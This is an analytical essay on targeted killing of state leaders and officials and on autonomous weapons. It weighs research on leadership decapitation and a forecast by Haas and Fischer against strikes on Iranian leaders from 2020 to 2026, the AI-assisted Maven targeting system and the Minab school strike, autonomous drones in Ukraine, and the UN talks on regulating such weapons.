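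Whether targeted killing is effective depends on its aim. *Analyzing the Legality and Effectiveness of US Targeted Killing* (2023) recommends first asking "effectiveness at doing what?" A strike may prevent one attack without weakening the group behind it, or weaken the group without ending the war.

Most of the statistical research concerns insurgents and terrorists. Patrick Johnston (2012) examined 118 attempts to kill or capture insurgent leaders in 90 campaigns. He compared successful attempts with failed ones, reasoning that the campaigns should otherwise be similar because luck often decides whether a bomb hits its target. Governments were more likely to defeat the insurgents after a success than after a failure, and violence was more likely to fall. Bryan Price (2012) followed 207 terrorist groups between 1970 and 2008 and found that groups that had lost a leader were more likely to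 end. The effect shrank as groups aged and could eventually disappear.

Jenna Jordan reached a much less favourable conclusion. In a 2009 study of nearly 300 cases in which groups had lost leaders since 1945, she found that removing the leader often did no good, and that it could be counterproductive against large, old or religious groups. Jordan (2014) explained this by pointing to bureaucracy and popular support. A group with rules and departments can replace its leader, and a group with local support can replace its losses. (Javier Jordan, who studied the drone campaign against al-Qaeda's central leadership, is a different scholar.)

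They disagree partly because they measured success differently. Jordan looked for groups that became inactive soon after losing a leader, while Price counted a group's end even if it came many years later. Jordan's comparison has another problem, because governments probably try hardest to kill the leaders of the groups that are hardest to destroy. Johnston's design handles this better, but it shows only that a hit is better than a miss. A government deciding whether to try at all also needs to know what harm a miss would do.

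Neither side's findings transfer easily to states. Price thought terrorist groups were vulnerable because their secrecy and heavy dependence on their leaders make succession difficult. Most states have deputies, ministries and an official line of succession, as well as the bureaucracy that Jordan considered a source of resilience. So although Price and Jordan disagree about terrorists, both explanations suggest that a state would usually survive the death of its leader.

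Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken (2009) compared successful and failed attempts to assassinate national leaders since 1875. They found that killing an autocrat made a move towards democracy more likely, but that small conflicts tended to intensify. Few of the assassins were foreign armed forces, so the study is weak evidence about the effects of air strikes in a war. The political scientist Robert Pape argued in 1996 that leaders are hard to find from the air and that their successors may not change policy. Warden published a reply the following year, but the failures in Iraq in 2003 support Pape's first point.

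Yet Haas and Fischer's forecast can come true even if targeted killings achieve little, because armed forces need only believe the killings work or find them easier than the alternatives. The worse consequence may come from the other side's precautions. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter so that its nuclear forces could receive a launch order even if an attack had killed the leadership. A leader who expects an aircraft to be sent to kill him has a reason to set up a similar system, or to let commanders fire without asking him. That would bring back the danger of inadvertent escalation that worried Haas in 2014.

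### Whether the norm is eroding

In fifteenth- and sixteenth-century Europe, rulers widely accepted the killing of foreign leaders. Senn and Troy describe how a norm against it then developed alongside the modern system of sovereign states, out of disgust at poison and treachery and fear of the disorder that would follow. The norm gives less protection to senior commanders during an armed conflict, when the law allows the other side to kill them as long as it does so without treachery. Existing law therefore allowed the attack on Yamamoto. Haas and Fischer's warning matters most for strikes that this rule does not cover, such as one on a president in peacetime or on a general in a confrontation that has not become an armed conflict.

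American practice offers some evidence of how such a norm can weaken. Banka and Quinn (2018), in *Killing Norms Softly*, found that between 1976 and 2001 US governments treated the ban on assassination as a tight constraint on the CIA, and perhaps as a complete bar to operations meant to kill particular people. After September 2001, officials reinterpreted it to allow the killing of suspected terrorists. At first they did not argue for this openly, but relied on what Banka and Quinn call "quasi-secrecy", a mixture of official silence, leaks and selective disclosure. The public gradually learned of the programme, which was already routine by the time officials defended it. Banka and Quinn concluded that the ban had become much narrower but had not disappeared.

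This suggests how autonomous killing might also become acceptable. But the ban was an American rule, and the audience for the leaks was mainly Congress, the courts and the public. A president could persuade all of them without persuading other governments.

Two other scholars reject the idea that the norm simply eroded. Großklaus, in *Friction, not erosion*, an article in the same special issue, traced the norm to state sovereignty, which shields heads of state, and to liberal thought, which condemns treacherous ways of killing. Governments can appeal to one against the other, so he thought the norm had been changing slowly for a long time and that scholars overstated the effect of shocks such as the attacks of 2001. Pratt (2022), in *Targeted Killing and Assassination*, found that the prohibitions still influenced how the United States used force, but that they now referred to something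 different.

Haas and Fischer's forecast depends largely on whether the new acceptance of targeted killing stops at terrorists. *Membership has its privileges* (2022) argued that it would. The paper compared the society of states to a "firewall" that had limited targeted killing to targets in violent groups outside it, despite the spread of drones. The American killing of the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in 2020 was already hard to reconcile with that argument when the paper appeared.

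Sophie Duroy and Luca Trenta argued in *Is the International Norm Against Assassination Dead?* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that the firewall had failed. They wrote days after the United States and Israel killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. In their view, the killing of terrorists became routine through repetition and respectable through generous readings of self-defence. Governments then extended the practice to scientists and officials and gradually stopped offering serious legal reasons. They did not consider the norm formally dead, because such killings outside an armed conflict remain unlawful and many states still object when they are the victims. Their account fits Haas and Fischer's expectation of "further weakening" much better than it fits the firewall theory, although it gives autonomous weapons little part in the process.

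New norms can also form without any public argument. Bode and Huelss (2018) argued in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* that the ways armed forces develop, test and use weapons can themselves create standards of what is appropriate. For example, an air force might buy an aircraft that proposes a target and gives its supervisor ten seconds to object. If instructors teach this procedure, testers check that crews can follow it, and other air forces copy it, ten seconds becomes the normal time for human judgment, although no government proposed it as a rule. Hurd makes the related point in *Targeted killing in international relations theory*, the closing essay of the special issue, that rules and state practice shape each other.

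This gives Haas and Fischer's argument a mechanism that does not depend on a dramatic strike. But the mechanism is hard to test, because armed forces routinely do many things that other states never accept as right. Showing that a practice had produced a norm would require evidence that people outside the air force treated the ten seconds as sufficient, such as a court ruling or another country's manual.

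### Regulation and control from the top

Haas and Fischer's doubts about regulation were reasonable in 2017. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons work by consensus, so one determined state can block a treaty. Another problem, which Rosert and Sauer (2020) identified in *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, is that autonomous weapons differ from the weapons that earlier campaigns opposed, and states cannot simply ban them as a category. Rosert and Sauer therefore wanted a rule requiring meaningful human control over the critical steps in choosing and attacking a target. Bode and colleagues (2023) thought international rules were difficult but not impossible, and suggested that a group of states might have to negotiate them outside the Geneva forum.

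Even a successful treaty of this kind would address only part of the problem Haas and Fischer describe. It could stop machines from choosing whom to kill, but a person could still order a missile strike on an enemy minister. Limits on targeted killing itself would have to come from the rules on sovereignty and the use of force, which Haas and Fischer expected to weaken.

Centralised control is also a limited safeguard. Presidents and senior commanders might forbid anyone else to approve a strike on another state's officials, because they themselves would have to deal with the retaliation. That would keep junior officers from starting a crisis on their own, but it wouldn't restrain a leader who wants the target dead, and a successor could relax it. Obama's White House kept unusually close control over drone strikes and used that control to run a large programme of targeted killing.

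Autonomy would also weaken central control through the loss of contact that Haas described in 2014. A president could approve the target's name, the area and the time limit before take-off, but might have no say after that.

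## Targeted killing and autonomous weapons from 2018 to 2026: the forecast and the record

States have begun to use targeted killing against other states, as Haas and Fischer expected. Since 2018 the United States and Israel have killed Iranian generals, ministers and, in 2026, the country's head of state. There is less support for their forecast about autonomous weapons, because no published account attributes any of these killings to one.

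### Strikes on leaders and officials

On 3 January 2020 an American Reaper drone fired missiles at two cars leaving Baghdad airport and killed Qassem Soleimani. He commanded the Quds Force, the foreign operations branch of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. President Trump ordered the strike, and a crew flew the drone remotely. *Article 51 Self-Defence Against Individuals* treats the killing as a sign that the practice was spreading. Agnès Callamard, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, judged it unlawful. She called it the first known case in which a government invoked self-defence to justify attacking another state's official in a third country.

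Iran fired ballistic missiles at American bases in Iraq five days later. The same morning, an Iranian air-defence unit expecting retaliation mistook a Ukrainian airliner for a cruise missile and shot it down, killing all 176 people on board. People made this mistake on their own, though it was the kind Haas had feared from machines in a crisis.

The weapon that came closest to autonomy was a machine gun on a parked pickup truck. On 27 November 2020 it killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the scientist who had led Iran's secret nuclear-weapons work, as he was driving. The New York Times reported in 2021 that an Israeli operator had fired it by satellite link from more than 1,000 miles away. Software corrected the aim for signal delay, the truck's shaking and the speed of Fakhrizadeh's car. A person still chose the victim and pulled the trigger, so the gun was remotely controlled rather than autonomous.

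On 1 April 2024 Israeli aircraft bombed a building in Iran's embassy compound in Damascus and killed Mohammad Reza Zahedi, a Quds Force general. Iran responded with more than 300 drones and missiles, its first direct attack on Israel from its own territory. That December a bomb hidden in an electric scooter killed Igor Kirillov, the head of Russia's nuclear, biological and chemical defence troops, outside a Moscow apartment block. The bomber set off the device remotely. Ukrainian officials said their security service had carried out the attack.

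Israel opened its twelve-day war against Iran on 13 June 2025 with air strikes on the country's commanders. The strikes killed Mohammad Bagheri, chief of staff of the armed forces; Hossein Salami, head of the Revolutionary Guards; and Amir Ali Hajizadeh, commander of the Guards' aerospace force. Israel said it had also killed nine nuclear scientists in the opening attack. Hajizadeh moved from an office to a nearby apartment during the strike, and the Israelis adjusted it to follow him, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel targets Iran's leaders with lethal expertise using new AI platform* (2026). Officials said they had redirected missiles in flight, whereas Haas had worried in 2014 about weapons that nobody could contact after launch.

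The war that the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026 also opened with an attack on leaders. Williams (2026) recounts in *'Thought they'd never be caught'* that the CIA had tracked the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, for months and learned that he would attend a meeting at his compound in central Tehran. At about 9:40 in the morning, long-range missiles from Israeli jets hit the compound and killed him. The attack also killed the defence minister, Aziz Nasirzadeh, and Salami's successor, Mohammad Pakpour. Firstpost quotes the message in which Israel's chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, cleared the pilots to strike.

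The killings continued for weeks. An Israeli air strike on 17 March killed Ali Larijani, secretary of the Supreme National Security Council. On 26 March Israel announced the death of Alireza Tangsiri, commander of the Guards' navy. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel assassinated Iran's navy chief* reported that Israeli officials feared he might one day lead the Guards and be more formidable than their current chief. By the end of the month the Israeli military put the number of senior officials killed at more than 250, not including Khamenei. It had killed them mainly with missiles fired from jets and drones.

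Killing Iran's leaders did not bring down its government. Khamenei's son Mojtaba, wounded in the attack on the compound, succeeded him about a week later. Al-Monitor's *The Iranian leaders killed in Israeli-US war* (2026) notes that Iran quickly replaced its dead and kept fighting. Trump nevertheless declared that killing so many leaders had achieved regime change. Ariel Levite, an Israeli security expert, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Israel had turned an occasional necessity into a strategy. That supports Haas and Fischer's emphasis on military theory, since a belief in striking leaders can persist despite disappointing results.

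The practice has spread only narrowly, though. Two allied governments carried out most of these killings, nearly all of them against Iran. Israel had also killed Iranian scientists before 2017, so some of the later killings continue an older campaign.

### What AI contributed

In 2026 Israel crippled Iran's air defences at the start of the war. Its drones could then patrol constantly, so it did not need autonomous aircraft to wait overhead for a leader to appear. Intelligence on leaders' whereabouts was harder to get. Israeli officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer that a new, classified AI platform searches stolen data for clues to leaders' movements. The data come from thousands of hacked sources, including street cameras and payment systems. Raz Zimmt, a former member of Israeli military intelligence, said that much of this material had always been available but that nobody could process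 it.

The platform therefore helps with the problem that defeated the American strikes on Iraq's leaders in 2003, which was finding the right person. It doesn't always succeed. In early March Israel destroyed a building in Qom where it expected the clerics choosing Khamenei's successor to meet, but they had met online. (An Israeli official said the aim was only to stop the meeting.)

As officials describe it, the platform is a decision-support system, because people choose whom to attack and other people fire. Israel keeps many methods secret, so it might have used an autonomous weapon in some poorly documented strike. But Israeli officials talked freely about their new AI, and none seems to have mentioned such a weapon. New technology combined with the old theory of striking leaders, as Haas and Fischer expected, but it mostly helped before anyone launched a weapon.

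### Maven and the school in Minab

American forces in the war relied on the Maven Smart System, targeting software built by Palantir. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that, with its help, the United States and Israel struck 13,000 targets within a month, including more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours. O'Connor includes Khamenei among the first day's targets, although Israeli officials attribute his death to their own spying and AI platform.

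Maven combines intelligence from many sources, identifies the most important targets and helps staff choose weapons for them. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) calls it a decision-support program. Staff plan strikes in it by clicking, dragging and dropping, which reduces hours or days of work to minutes, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Maven is not an autonomous weapon because it neither launches anything nor attacks a target without a human decision.

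It is less clear how much thought goes into each decision. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, although many people worked at once and had probably prepared much of the list before the war. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that operators had very little time to review what the system gave them. If other armed forces come to accept such short reviews as normal, they may change the norm tacitly, as Bode describes.

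On the first day, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor counts 156 civilians killed, including 120 children, while others put the death toll at more than 170. The strike is the clearest example so far of how AI-assisted targeting can go wrong, although it was not a targeted killing, because it was an attack on a building.

The United States had classified the site as an Iranian naval facility. An analyst flagged changes there in 2019, but the note never reached the people planning the strike, and the relevant computer systems were not connected. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* takes this account from the Los Angeles Times. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) also traces the error to an intelligence record that nobody had properly updated.

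Accounts differ on what the software did with the bad information. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision, and Semafor's sources blamed people. Crootof's *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026) groups the strike with American attacks that killed civilians in Afghanistan in 2015 and 2021. Outlook India reported in September 2026 that Palantir said there was no evidence its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

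Most of these accounts can be true at the same time. Maven may have worked as designed and recommended a site from an old record, and an officer may have approved it without knowing about the analyst's note. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that AI that merely copies existing military procedures can speed up such errors.

Reporters also disagree about the role of Claude, a language model made by Anthropic and built into Maven, though it did not fire anything in either account. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. According to The New York Times (2026), Claude does not create targets directly but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest.

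### Drones that choose targets in Ukraine

Better evidence of autonomous weapons comes from Ukraine, where jamming has pushed both sides towards them for the reason Haas gave in 2014. Most of the "AI drones" there are semi-autonomous. A pilot marks a vehicle on a screen, and software steers the drone through the last stretch of its flight if the radio link fails.

Some drones reportedly have more autonomy. In October 2023 New Scientist reported that Ukraine's Saker Scout, a small quadcopter, had attacked on its own, and its maker confirmed small-scale use of this mode. According to their maker, the drones that killed soldiers near Bakhmut also identified their own targets. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said Russia's V2U attack drone could search for and select targets by itself.

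None of these sources is neutral, because manufacturers want to sell drones and Ukraine wants to draw attention to Russian weapons. Campaigners for a treaty provide the most useful check, since they have little reason to play the problem down. They say that drones able to strike independently have appeared in select instances but have not been widely rolled out, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

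Nobody seems to have reported one of these drones hunting a particular person, who is much harder for software to recognise than a tank. So far, autonomous weapons and targeted killing have developed largely separately.

### Who approves a strike

In May 2013 Obama issued guidance for strikes on terrorist suspects outside "areas of active hostilities", the government's term for war zones. It required near-certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed, and a judgment that capture was not feasible. The target also had to pose a continuing, imminent threat to Americans. Officials from several departments reviewed each proposed target, and the president made the decision when they disagreed or when the target was an American.

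Trump replaced this guidance in 2017. Under the new rules, the president approved a general plan for each country, and commanders could choose individual targets without White House review. Targets no longer had to pose an imminent threat. These changes confirmed the early signs of looser control that Haas and Fischer had noted in their article. Biden suspended Trump's rules in January 2021, and in October 2022 he again required the president's approval to add a person to the target list. CBS News reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth relaxed the limits again in February 2025, giving commanders more freedom. No public text seems to have replaced his directive, so the looser system is probably still in force.

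Looser rules make it harder to tell how AI affects civilian harm. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found that civilian harm from American strikes in Somalia rose when the military introduced early AI tools, and found no evidence that the tools reduced it. But Trump also relaxed the rules for strikes there in 2017, the year the Pentagon began Project Maven, and the looser rules could account for some of the increase.

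All these rules covered terrorist suspects. The president still decided whether to kill another state's leaders. Trump personally ordered Soleimani's death, and in June 2025, according to unnamed American officials, he vetoed an Israeli plan to kill Khamenei. Eight months later he went to war under a joint plan that included killing Khamenei in the opening attack. In Khamenei's case, centralised control only delayed the killing until Trump changed his mind, which fits Haas and Fischer's modest hopes for such control.

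An alliance can also divide responsibility. Israel took on the hunt for Iran's leaders, and Levite described the American attitude as "we can't kill them, but we'll be more than happy if you do". American officials replied that the division of labor reflected each side's capabilities and had nothing to do with legal obstacles.

### The talks in Geneva

Regulation has moved about as slowly as Haas and Fischer expected. In 2019 the states meeting in Geneva endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles. In December 2023 the UN General Assembly voted 152 to 4 for a non-binding resolution on the risks of autonomous weapons, with the United States in favour and Russia against. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called in 2023 for states to conclude a legally binding treaty by 2026.

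On 21 November 2026 governments in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but left open whether it would be legally binding. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed full negotiations but could not get the consensus the Geneva forum requires. The United States had suggested a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Campaigners accused both countries of blocking stronger language, ABC News reports. Humanitarian groups complained that military AI was advancing far faster than diplomacy, according to Foulkes's *Killer robots* (2026).

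A binding text in 2028 would still count against the forecast. But a ban on autonomous weapons would not have prevented any of the strikes on leaders described here because, as far as anyone has reported, people selected every target.

### The forecast against the record

| Claim | Evidence for | Evidence against | Was autonomy the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted killing will spread to relations between states | Soleimani in 2020, Iran's commanders in 2025, Khamenei in 2026 | Mostly two allied governments attacking one country | No. People selected the targets and fired. |
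| Autonomous weapons will help it spread | Drones in Ukraine have chosen targets; AI helped Israel find leaders | No known killing of a chosen individual by an autonomous weapon | Not so far. AI helped mainly with intelligence. |
| Norms on the use of force will weaken | Governments openly claim the killing of state officials | Such killings outside armed conflict remain unlawful, and many victim states object | No. Ordinary missiles and drones were enough. |
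| Centralised control will reduce the effect but not remove it | Trump reportedly vetoed killing Khamenei in 2025, then went to war under a plan that included it | Little, though nobody has tested such control on an autonomous weapon | No. The decisions were political. |
| Regulation is unlikely to prevent the spread | No binding rules after nine years of formal talks | States now aim for an accord by 2028 | Only in part. Autonomy is the subject of the talks, but the killings did not depend on it. |
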